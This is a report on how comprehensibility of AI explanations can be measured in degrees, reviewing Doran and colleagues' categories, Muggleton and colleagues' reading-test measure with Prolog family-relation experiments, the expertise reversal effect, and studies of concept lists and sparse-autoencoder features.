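# Graded comprehensibility: measuring how easily people can compile and understand the symbols a model emits

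## Why comprehensibility comes in degrees

In AI research, comprehensibility is how easily a person can work out from a system's output how the system got from its input to its conclusion. It is a topic in explainable AI, which tries to make machines' decisions understandable to the people who use the machines or are affected by the decisions. Many AI systems give only an answer, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a label for a photograph. Others also give a few words, a rule, a picture or a written chain of reasoning. These additions are seldom explanations by themselves. A reader has to put the explanation together from them, and how quickly and how well this goes can vary.

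Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) concluded in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* that comprehensibility is a matter of degree. To clear up confusion over terms, they searched conference papers from 2007 to 2016 in computational linguistics, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh". For "explain", they also looked at which words appeared nearby. It seemed to them that researchers sometimes wanted to probe a system's mechanism and at other times wanted to see how a particular input led to a particular output. Word counts can show that usage differs between fields, but not that the categories Doran and colleagues went on to draw up are right, so those categories have to be judged separately.

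### Three kinds of system

An *opaque* system returns predictions without showing the user how or why it made them. This may be because the owner keeps the code secret, or because even reading the code would give no insight into the method's reasoning.

A user of an *interpretable* system can see, study and understand how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. A regression model, for example, multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a user with some technical knowledge can compare the weights to see which features count most. Deep neural networks build their own features and transform them many times, and Doran and colleagues consider them "unlikely to be interpretable by most users".

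A *comprehensible* system emits symbols along with its output. These symbols, mostly words but also pictures, let the user relate properties of the input to the output. Doran and colleagues' examples are t-SNE, which displays data with many dimensions as a flat map, and images that show what parts of a vision network respond to.

Interpretable and comprehensible systems improve on opaque ones in different ways. An interpretable system must have a visible mechanism, while a comprehensible system emits symbols that a user can reason over, even if its mechanism is hidden. A system can be both. Doran and colleagues list decision trees as interpretable, and a decision tree printed as a set of if-then rules also gives the reader symbols.

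They illustrate the difference with a doctor. Most patients treat a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When she explains a diagnosis to a patient, she names a few high-level indicators that the tests revealed and leaves out how the tests work. She is behaving like a comprehensible system, and the indicators are her symbols. When she explains it to a colleague, she can outline the technical reasoning that led from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis. She is then behaving like an interpretable system, because the colleague can check whether she gave each piece of evidence a reasonable weight. The diagnosis is the same both times, but the listeners have different backgrounds and want the explanation for different purposes.

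### The argument for degrees

A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, and the user is responsible for "compiling and comprehending the symbols", as Doran and colleagues put it. In their example, a system receives a picture and emits words along with its output. The user notices that the words name objects in the picture, and then that such objects often occur together in a factory. She makes that link from her own knowledge, which she may never have put into words and which is often only an intuition about how input, symbols and output are related. This work is easier with some systems than with others because some symbols fit what the user already knows and others do not. Doran and colleagues equate the degree of a system's comprehensibility with the relative ease or difficulty of this work.

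That last step is more a definition than an inference, and one can accept everything before it and still balk. Ease is different from success. Doran and colleagues remark that users differ in their tolerance: some will happily draw arbitrary relationships between the objects, while others accept a link only under tight constraints. The tolerant user presumably finishes sooner. If ease is all that matters, the system is more comprehensible to her, even if the explanation she arrives at is worthless. (The danger that each user will deduce a different explanation is what leads Doran and colleagues to propose that systems should do the reasoning themselves.)

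Doran and colleagues also write of "a system's comprehensibility", as if each system had a single value. But if comprehensibility depends heavily on the user's own knowledge, the value must change with the user, and a figure for a system means little unless we know whose ease of understanding it describes. By the same reasoning, interpretability should also come in degrees, since it depends on what the user knows, but Doran and colleagues apply the word "graded" only to comprehensibility.

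They never define "compiling" and propose no measure of either part of the work, so this report uses working definitions from here on. The "reader" is whoever has to understand the symbols. *Compilation* is the reader's work of picking out the emitted symbols, recognising what they stand for and fitting them together. *Comprehension* is her reasoning with the compiled symbols about how input and output are related. In the factory case, a reader compiles the symbols when she matches the words to the objects and sees that they belong together. She comprehends when she uses them to work out why the system gave that output, and what it would probably give for a picture without those objects.

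There is no sharp border between recognising words and seeing how the output follows, because a reader often has to reason a little before she recognises anything. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. A reader who doesn't know a word needs another word, but better vocabulary won't help someone who knows every word and still can't see how the output follows.

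### Older demands on what machines learn

The demand that machines produce something readable is much older than the term "explainable AI". Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, wanted programs that learn general descriptions from examples to produce results similar in meaning and structure to what a human expert might write after observing the same things. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quote his postulate that the components should be "comprehensible as single 'chunks' of information, directly interpretable in natural language". A chunk is something the reader takes in as one unit. Every component of a description can meet this standard and still leave the reader to work out how many of them fit together.

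Donald Michie, another early researcher in machine learning, turned readability into a set of criteria in 1988. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, report them in his wording:

- The *weak* criterion requires only that a system use sample data to improve its performance on later data.
- The *strong* criterion requires in addition that it "communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form".
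- The *ultra-strong* criterion requires that the communication also be "operationally effective", so that the user understands the update and whatever follows from it.

Doran and colleagues say that their comprehensible systems echo the strong and ultra-strong criteria. A system meets the strong criterion if it outputs symbols, even if nobody can understand them, whereas the ultra-strong criterion depends on how the output affects the reader. Schmid and colleagues observe that systems for inductive logic programming, which learn rules in formal logic from examples, clearly meet the first two criteria, but that hardly anyone had checked the third, ultra-strong one. So they devised a score for it, based on how accurately readers apply a set of rules to new cases after studying it.

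Later authors disagree about how much the ultra-strong criterion demands. Schmid and colleagues require the user to understand the rules. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, require people to perform better after studying what the machine has learned than after studying only the examples. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use the same baseline but require the joint performance of user and system to exceed it. A system could fail either of these stricter versions even though its readers understand the rules perfectly, because the examples alone would have taught them as much. In every version, a system either meets the criterion or doesn't. Doran and colleagues' notion covers the cases in between, where some readers partly understand the symbols, with some trouble.

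### One notion or two

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, found Doran and colleagues' distinction between comprehensible and interpretable systems unnecessary in practice. They use "interpretability" for both, meaning the extent to which a human can understand an explanation. In their view, a hidden mechanism limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model, and they already call that accuracy "fidelity".

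Besold and Uckelman point out that a comprehensible system may still have inner workings that are a black box, provided that it gives the user symbols to reason and act on. They call such a system a "communicating black box".

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Markus and colleagues also describe a quantity that comes in degrees and depends on the human, and they also separate it from whether the explanation is true to the model. But their merger loses a way to mark that understanding a regression equation takes different knowledge from understanding a few words attached to a photograph. Doran and colleagues' usage is more convenient for testing readers, because the test doesn't require the mechanism to be visible.

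Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) differ in a more important way. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they reserve "comprehensibility" for systems that are also interactive, meaning that a person can explore the explanation step by step or correct the system. A printed rule that every reader grasps at once would not qualify. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are closer to Michalski, defining comprehensibility as a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that humans understand. Like Doran and colleagues, they hold that understandability depends on both the model and its audience. They also note that comprehensibility is hard to quantify, so researchers usually tie it to the model's complexity, which does not take the audience into account.

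### Reading a small logic program

A very small set of symbols is enough to show what the reader's work consists of. Muggleton and colleagues print a program of three rules and two facts next to a reading-comprehension exercise for language learners, because they think that the two call for the same kind of test. With its signs spelled out as words, the program runs:

```
p(X,Y)  if  p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
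p1(X,Y) if  father(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) if  mother(X,Y)

father(john,mary)
mother(mary,harry)
```

The question is whether p(john,harry) holds.

The original is in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The word before the brackets names a relation, or predicate, and the brackets list the things it relates, in order. For example, father(john,mary) means that John is the father of Mary. Capital letters are placeholders for anyone.

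The first line then means that p holds between X and Y if there is some Z such that p1 holds between X and Z and between Z and Y. The next two lines define p1. Because lines with the same left-hand side are joined by an "or", p1 holds between X and Y if X is the father or the mother of Y. A placeholder keeps its value only within its own line, so the Y in the second line need not be the Y in the first.

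To answer the question, the reader substitutes John for X and Harry for Y in the first line, then looks for a Z that satisfies both conditions. John is Mary's father, so the second line gives p1(john,mary). Mary is Harry's mother, so the third line gives p1(mary,harry). Both conditions hold when Z is Mary, so the answer is yes.

Someone can follow each of those steps correctly and get the right answer without noticing that p means "grandparent". The relation p1 means "parent", and a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The names p and p1 don't indicate this, and a learning system that introduces a helper relation such as p1 will usually give it a similarly arbitrary name.

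Readers can stop compiling at different points here. One reader has three linked rules and must work through them again for every new pair of people. Another reaches the concept "grandparent", a chunk in Michalski's sense, and can then answer from what she knows about families. Their answers may be equally good, but the first reader has to do more work for each pair.

The work also changes if one writes the same relation without the helper, as Schmid and colleagues did for some of their readers:

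```
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
```

Each line is now easy enough to understand by itself, but the reader has to notice that the four lines cover every combination of father and mother, so the sex of the people makes no difference. Someone who stops after two lines will think the relation is "grandfather". The two programs give the same answer for every pair of people, so any difference in how hard they are to read comes from the symbols.

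In April 2016, Schmid and colleagues gave versions of this problem to 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück, all of whom had passed a course in Prolog. Fifty students named the relation correctly and, on average, answered 6.56 of seven questions about it correctly. Another 23 gave a wrong name, often one that was too narrow, such as "grandfather" or "grandson", but still averaged 5.04. The remaining five gave no name and averaged 3.4. Five questions were true-or-false and two had four possible answers, so guessing would yield about three correct answers. The 23 as a group had therefore understood something, but it is harder to tell how much, partly because the averages pool both programs above, along with versions in which meaningless labels replaced "father" and "mother". A student who gave the wrong name and got five out of seven may also have traced the rules line by line and made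 occasional mistakes, or she may have settled on "grandfather", stopped looking at the rules, and scored on every question where the narrower word happens to give the same answer.

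## Choosing the symbols, the readers and the questions

A student who takes the rules to define "grandfather" gets full marks if the questions are about grandfathers and none if they are about grandmothers, even though her understanding of the rules is the same. Her score is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, which version of the rules she read, and what she knew beforehand. A tester therefore has to fix the symbols, the readers and the questions before measuring comprehensibility.

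Researchers must specify the exact form of the symbols they test, including the layout. The grandparent rules, for example, can be written with or without a helper relation, and with familiar words or meaningless labels. In pilot studies for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people found rules easier to follow on separate lines than in paragraphs, and with the conditions in blue and the outcomes in orange. In the experiments themselves, participants also had a small dictionary next to the rules, which listed bagels as grains, for example. The scores therefore measure how easily people understand the rules when they have the colours and the dictionary to help them.

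### A reading test for rules

Muggleton and colleagues took the idea for their measure from school reading tests, which measure a pupil's comprehension by the proportion of questions she answers correctly. In the example they reprint, the pupil reads that people long believed chimpanzees to be the cleverest animals after man, but that there is now proof that dolphins may be cleverer. She then has to say which animals people think may be the cleverest. A pupil who only looks for the word "cleverest" will find chimpanzees next to it and give the wrong answer.

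For a set of rules P and a population of readers S, they define the comprehensibility C(S,P) as the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new material after studying P briefly and without seeing it again. The new material must be a random sample from the rules' domain. If n readers answer m questions each, the estimate of C(S,P) is the total number of correct answers divided by n × m.

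Mean accuracy does not show how understanding varies among readers. On yes-or-no questions, a mean of 75 percent could mean that every reader gets three quarters right, or that half the readers understand everything and the other half guess.

*Brief study* has no fixed length. Muggleton and colleagues separately define inspection time as the time readers actually take. Two scores are hard to compare if one group had a minute and the other had ten, and neither score measures the understanding a doctor might build over months of working with a system.

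*Without further sight* means that the reader can't look at the rules again while she answers. She can't trace them line by line for each new case unless she has memorised them, so the condition favours people who have reached a concept such as "grandparent". But it also partly tests memory. Someone who can follow fifty rules perfectly while looking at them may fail once they are gone, and many real users can keep the explanation on the screen. Testers don't always apply the condition. Muggleton and colleagues showed the program again alongside the first question in their 2018 experiment on family relations, and Lage and colleagues left the rules in view throughout, so neither experiment strictly measured C(S,P).

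*New material* keeps readers from succeeding by memorizing answers. (The dolphin question lacks this safeguard because it is about the passage itself.) Random sampling hardly distinguishes readers who understand a rare relation from those who don't. The family tree in the 2018 experiment has 17 people, which gives 272 ordered pairs of different people, and only 16 of these pair a grandparent with a grandchild. Someone who understood nothing and always answered "no" would be right about 256 pairs, or 94 percent. The student who thinks the relation is "grandfather" would be wrong only about the eight pairs with a grandmother, so she would score 97 percent. In practice, Muggleton and colleagues wrote a fixed set of seven questions for each relation. A hand-written set can contain more true cases, but then the score depends on who wrote it.

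### Comparing two models instead

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) follows Muggleton and colleagues but defines comprehensibility as a comparison. For a given task, one model is more comprehensible than another if a human user makes fewer mistakes applying it to new random samples from the task's domain.

Comparing two models makes their scores easier to interpret. It is hard to say whether 80 percent is a good score, but if two groups answer the same questions about two models, lucky guesses help both groups about equally. The user also doesn't have to work from memory, because Fürnkranz and colleagues drop the conditions about brief study and further sight. But their definition only ranks models. It doesn't measure how much more comprehensible one model is than another, and it can't be applied to one model without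 another to compare it with. They also write of "a human user" without saying which one, whereas Muggleton and colleagues name the population. This matters because two users may well rank the same two models in opposite orders.

A trivial model does very well on either definition, because nobody makes mistakes in applying a model that always predicts the most common class. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept this and use separate terms for two other qualities. They call a model *justifiable* to the extent that it agrees with the user's prior knowledge, and *plausible* to the extent that she accepts it as an explanation. Anyone can apply their example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but nobody should believe it. I think keeping these qualities separate from comprehensibility is a strength of the definition, because otherwise a reader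 who understood the rule about odd-numbered days and rejected it would count as someone who hadn't understood it.

### What each question demands of the reader

Both definitions concern applying rules to new cases, but people also want to do other things with an explanation. The four-line version of the grandparent rules, with the facts father(john,mary) and mother(mary,harry), can serve as an example.

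- To *verify* that p(john,harry) holds, the reader looks for a line that fits and can stop as soon as she finds one. To reject a pair, she has to rule out all four lines.
- To *predict*, she has to supply the answer herself, for example by naming everyone for whom p(john,Y) holds. With two facts this is trivial, but in a tree of 17 people she has to follow every branch below John.
- A *counterfactual* question is about a change: would p(john,harry) still hold if the first fact were mother(john,mary)? She has to work out the answer twice and compare. If she has to propose a change that would alter the answer, she also has to discover that swapping "father" and "mother" never does.
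- To *describe* the relation, she has to take in all four lines and see what they amount to together.
- To *find an error*, she needs to know what the rules should have been. Suppose the line for a mother's son's children is missing. Each remaining line is correct, John and Harry still come out right, and only six of the 272 pairs in the tree come out wrong.

So a reader can easily use the rules to check whether the relation holds for John and Harry, but will find it hard to put the relation into words or to notice that a line covering six of the 16 true pairs is missing.

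Lage and colleagues compared three of these tasks. Their rules recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew. Readers took longest on counterfactual questions in five of the six experiments. These questions took on average 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and the odds of a correct answer were 31 to 82 percent lower. The smallest difference in time and the smallest in odds came from the same experiment and may be due to chance. Verification also took 4 to 16 seconds longer than prediction, but readers were right at least as often, perhaps because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess.

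The order of the tasks can change with other symbols. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), prediction took the most mental arithmetic. The explanations gave each feature a weight, and a reader could predict by multiplying each feature's value by its weight, adding the results and comparing the sum with a threshold. Some readers did well on the counterfactual task using strategies that ignored the explanation, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the reader understood the symbols.

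*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a counterfactual test that guards against this. The reader sees a question about a text and a model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a different question about the same text. She predicts again after seeing the explanation, which is credited only with the improvement in her prediction.

People can also predict well without being able to describe the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), readers predicted an AI's decisions and wrote down the pattern they saw in them. Of 23 readers who predicted at least 80 percent of the decisions correctly, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Coding short written answers is imprecise, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result fits a distinction between *functional* and *structural* understanding that Sokol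 and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, take from earlier work. Functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a lamp, is often enough for prediction. Structural understanding of the lamp means knowing that the switch closes a circuit.

*STL* (2023) reports an experiment on finding errors. People read rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at what time, and used them to judge whether a system would behave as it should. The evidence suggests that being formal isn't enough to make such rules readable. Participants with training in formal methods were overconfident about how readable the rules were.

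### Who is reading

Domain knowledge determines which symbols a reader must decode. Muggleton and colleagues call a symbol *public* for a population if everyone in it already knows the symbol, and *private* otherwise, so the same word can be public for cardiologists and private for their patients. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) complain that many explanations use terms such as distances, weights and hidden layers. Data scientists can understand these terms, but experts in medicine or other fields where the models are applied tend to call the models black boxes.

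Training in the notation is a different matter, and someone can know a field well and still lack it. If a linear model uses an object's length, the weight on length is ten times as large in metres as in decimetres, although the predictions are the same. An untrained reader may conclude that length has become more important. With logic programs, too, training probably matters. In a pilot for the 2018 experiment, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in Prolog, answered every question correctly. The Osnabrück students, with less training, averaged 5.9 out of seven on the grandparent problem. (The London students worked on paper and the others online, so the comparison is rough.)

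Readers also differ in how much they can hold in mind at once (their working memory). This matters most when they can't see the rules. Knowledge helps readers hold more. For example, a reader who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA in the letters CIAFBINSA has three items to remember instead of nine.

A single ranking of explanations may not hold for all readers, because an aid that helps novices can hinder people who already know the material. Instructional researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" here means knowledge of the particular task, not professional standing.

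Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, used the speech in which Othello deliberates over murdering his wife. Half of their readers got the original text, and the other half got it with a modern English explanation under each line. The novices were 20 Sydney school students who didn't know the play, and the experts were 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who worked with Shakespeare. Everyone had seven minutes to read the speech at least twice before answering ten questions, seven on details and three on the speech as a whole. The mean scores were:

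| Readers | Questions | With notes | Without notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Details (maximum 10) | 5.50 | 3.20 |
| Students | Whole speech (maximum 12) | 5.40 | 3.40 |
| Experts | Details (maximum 10) | 6.00 | 8.36 |
| Experts | Whole speech (maximum 12) | 4.91 | 9.55 |

On the speech as a whole, experts with notes did slightly worse than students with notes. Of the 11 experts who had notes, seven mentioned comparing them with their own understanding of the text, and seven said the notes interrupted their reading. However, the layout made the notes hard to skip, and the notes gave only one reading of lines that allow several. Two of the experts disagreed with the readings given. The notes may have hindered experts partly because they were open to dispute, and an AI system that let experts hide its explanations might hinder them less.

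The effect is also unusually large here, with a difference of nearly three standard deviations for the experts' answers on the whole speech. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. On average, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, more support helped learners with little prior knowledge by 0.505 standard deviations and set back those with much prior knowledge by 0.428. But *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites contradictory findings, including one in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more. Sometimes the extra help has no effect. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites a case in which advanced students could read an equation by itself and gained nothing from added text.

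### Quoting a single score

A comprehensibility score applies only to the combination of symbols, readers and task that was tested. People will still want a single score for each system, because they have to choose between systems and can't test every combination. Schools similarly give a pupil one mark for reading.

Some evidence supports them. If one explanation beats another on every task, it hardly matters which task the tester picks. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), whose study Muggleton and colleagues summarise, compared rules that each stand alone with rules that must be read in order. With the independent rules, readers answered multiple-choice questions faster and more accurately, and their descriptions of the classes were three times as accurate. Lage and colleagues likewise found that more complex rules slowed readers similarly in all three tasks, even though some tasks took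 much longer.

Their experiments were poorly suited to finding differences between readers, though. The aliens and the dictionary were meant to make prior knowledge irrelevant, and only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. So the results give some reason to expect a ranking to carry over between tasks, but much less reason to expect it to carry over between audiences.

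The Othello scores show how a single average can mislead. For an audience of equal numbers of students and experts, the mean score on the whole speech is 5.2 with notes and 6.5 without, so the plain text looks more comprehensible. With three students to every expert, the means are 5.3 and 4.9, so the annotated text looks more comprehensible. The ranking reverses only because the mix of readers changed. A single score is reasonable for choosing between explanations for one fairly uniform audience, if whoever quotes it also reports who the readers were, how long they studied and what they had to do.

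## Testing whether readers recognise what the symbols stand for

When a reader misclassifies new cases, her score doesn't show whether she failed to recognise the symbols or recognised them and then reasoned badly. To find out, a tester has to measure compilation separately, and the simplest way is to ask the reader what a symbol stands for.

Muggleton and colleagues define two measures of whether readers recognise what a symbol stands for. Both concern what a reader does with a private symbol, such as the helper p1 in the grandparent rules. Once she sees that p1 means "parent", she can replace it with a public symbol, one she already knew.

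*Predicate recognition*, R(S,p), is the share of attempts in which readers from population S give a relation p its correct public name after seeing its definition under a private name. If 50 of 78 readers recognise "grandparent", R is 0.64. *Naming time*, N(S,p), is the mean time readers spend studying the rules before they offer a public name. A computer can record this time without being given the correct name, so N would be a convenient substitute for R if slow readers were usually wrong.

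R works only for relations that readers already have a word for. If a learning program invents a relation that has no everyday name, readers can't name it correctly, however well they understand the rules.

### Naming four family relations

The Osnabrück students who worked on the grandparent rules were part of a larger experiment that measured recognition and naming time for four relations. Of the 87 students who started, three didn't finish, and Muggleton and colleagues excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. Excluding them probably raised the averages a little.

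After a practice problem about siblings, all the students worked through grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, in that order. For each relation they saw a family tree, the facts and the rules. They answered seven questions and said in their own words what p meant. Three things varied:

- *Familiar names.* Some students saw "father", "mother" and people's first names. Others saw q1, q2 and two-letter codes. The relation to be named was p for everyone.
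- *The helper.* Each student had the helper p1 in two of the four problems.
- *The moment of naming.* Some students had to name p before answering the questions and others afterwards.

Each has two options, so the design has eight combinations (2×2×2). Great-grandparent needs eight lines without the helper and three with it. Ancestor, unlike great-grandparent, is recursive, meaning its definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y.

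| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score with the correct name | Mean score with a wrong name | Mean score with no name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 (36%) | 6.68 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 (64%) | 6.56 | 5.04 | 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 (69%) | 6.76 | 5.78 | 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 (41%) | 5.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

Students who found the right name scored higher on every relation than those who gave a wrong one (p < 0.001 each time). The gap is widest for ancestor, where students who gave a wrong name scored 3.08, about what guessing would yield. The kind of mistake may matter here. A name that is too narrow, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, still fits some of the true cases, but wrong names for ancestor were typically too broad, such as "related". Someone who thinks p means "related" will accept a grandson as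 his grandfather's ancestor.

The fixed order makes it hard to compare the relations. Ancestor came last, when the students may have been tired. Grandfather has the shortest rules of the four and was recognised least often, but it also came first, when the format was new.

Time was a weak guide to understanding. Slower students tended to score lower, but the correlation between time and score over all four problems was −0.38, so time accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Naming time was also a weak guide. Students who gave the correct name were faster than those who gave a wrong one for every relation except ancestor, but the difference was significant only for grandfather without the helper. For ancestor with the helper, students who gave no name finished sooner than those who gave the correct one, presumably because they gave up quickly. The measurement also differs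 from the definition of N, because the clock started only when the naming question appeared, after the students had seen the rules and, in some groups, answered seven questions about them.

Muggleton and colleagues suggest that a system could offer examples when a user is slow to name a relation. Naming time is a rough signal, but this use of it seems reasonable because an unnecessary example does little harm.

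Muggleton and colleagues expected the helper to be most useful for great-grandparent, because it shortens those rules the most. It raised scores on that relation by an estimated 1.59 points, but only among students who had meaningless labels and named the relation last, and the result was marginal (p = 0.09). The students fell into four groups, depending on whether they had familiar names or meaningless labels and when they named the relation. If the helper made no difference in any group, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value this low about 31 percent of the time. Muggleton and colleagues call the result a partial confirmation, which is generous. But each comparison had only about ten students with the helper and ten without it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

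### Whether the name helps

The scores don't show whether finding the right name helped the students who found it. The name may have spared them from tracing the rules for each pair. But students who are good at tracing the rules will answer correctly anyway, and are also more likely to notice what the rules define. Muggleton and colleagues accept that their result fits either explanation.

Muggleton and colleagues' pilot in London suggests that names help. The students did not have to name the relations until they had answered the questions. About a third made notes, which show that some had already named the relations without being told to. The researchers infer that this made the questions easier. It may have, but most of the students answered everything correctly, so the note-takers could hardly have done better than the rest.

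In Osnabrück, where the testers decided who had to name the relation first, naming it didn't raise scores. This is good evidence against naming as a study technique, but weaker evidence about whether knowing the name helps. Telling a student to find a name doesn't help her if she can't see that p means "ancestor", and students who can see it may well have done so without the instruction, as some of the London students did.

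The evidence about familiar names inside the rules is better, because the testers controlled which students saw "father" and which saw q1. Students who saw the familiar names scored higher on all four relations, although the difference was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03) and marginal for great-grandparent (p = 0.07). The London students did about equally well with both sets of labels. Familiar names therefore seem to help readers with moderate training, probably because these readers have one fewer thing to recognise.

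If so, a system could rename its private symbols before anyone reads them. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Several language models each receive a set of rules with placeholders for names and propose meaningful names three times. The models then choose the best of their own suggestions, and judges score the finalists. A high score shows that the judges find a name apt, but only a test like the one in Osnabrück can show whether it helps readers answer more questions correctly.

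### Finding a named concept in a picture

Symbols that are already public can also be hard to recognise. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph that a model has classified as a bedroom, with an explanation in the form of a weighted list of 37 concepts. The list begins with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. To use it, a reader has to decide which of the 37 concepts are in the photograph, and she may overlook the fan on the ceiling even though she knows what a fan is. Testers measure recognition of such symbols by showing people pictures and asking which concepts are present.

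Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three groups looked at ten photographs and marked which concepts they saw, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. A fourth group got no concepts, only example images for each type of scene. For each photograph, participants also chose which of four scenes they thought the model had predicted.

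| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts when the list was longer. They also spent less time on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, so it isn't clear whether long lists overwhelm people or make them hurry. The added concepts may also have been harder to recognise.

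The last column shows how these mistakes affected the choice of scene. For the three concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the scene from the concepts that people had marked. They used only photographs for which the correct concepts would lead to the model's own prediction, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. Participants didn't have to do any arithmetic, so the missing 35 points or so come from failures to recognise concepts or from errors in the dataset's labels. Oddly, longer lists hardly worsened these results, perhaps because the concepts that people missed had little weight in the calculation.

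Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods draw on hundreds. The advice to use fewer is sound, but the evidence for a limit of 32 is weaker. Recognition declined gradually, and nobody had to work with a list longer than 32. The limit rests largely on participants' stated preferences. When they could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts and saw how accurate each explanation was, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6 percent chose 64.

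The same study examined how *learnable* the concepts are, meaning how well a simple model can learn to detect them in images. On a precision score adjusted for how rare each item is, the median was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than any of the concepts in its explanation: toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. This casts doubt on the idea that the model first finds a toilet and then infers a bathroom. It is little evidence about human readers, who can easily recognise a toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that some of the concepts are hard for people as well, but only the experiment with the 125 participants is relevant to that claim.

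People make mistakes even when they have a single, clear concept to look for. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had nine Mechanical Turk workers check each of 300 images for concepts such as "lizard" and found an error rate of about 13 percent. An error rate this high badly distorts the results for rare concepts. Suppose ten of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A worker who is wrong 13 percent of the time will find about nine of them but also report lizards in about 129 images that have none, so a tester who counted her reports would conclude that lizards are common.

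Testers can also watch what people do when a system gets a concept wrong. A *concept bottleneck model* first decides which named concepts are present and then derives its answer from them, and users can often correct those concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants' odds of changing a concept were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly as when it had detected them correctly. So people did notice mistakes, but the regression implies that a typical participant changed a concept in only about 12 percent of the trials with a wrong detection, or 35 percent excluding people who didn't use the controls. Someone who leaves a mistake alone may have missed it or may not have bothered to correct it.

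People also make changes for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In the lay study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), most changes by participants with accurate models were adjustments rather than corrections, apparently made to see how the model would respond. These participants' recall of the concepts eventually improved. Practice can therefore raise a recognition score, and a tester who measures it only once, at the start, may underestimate how well regular users will recognise the symbols.

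### Features without a name

Some symbols come from inside a neural network and are identified only by a number until somebody labels them. These symbols, called *features*, are patterns of activity that are strong for some inputs and weak for others. A feature may be a single neuron, or it may come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing that people can recognise.

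An odd-one-out task can test whether a feature has a recognisable meaning before anyone chooses a label for it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used such a task. The reader sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Over 56 features of a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65 percent, and it reached 78 percent for texts that activated the feature most strongly. Readers scored above 80 percent on a third of the features but below 30 percent on one in seven, which were hardly recognisable.

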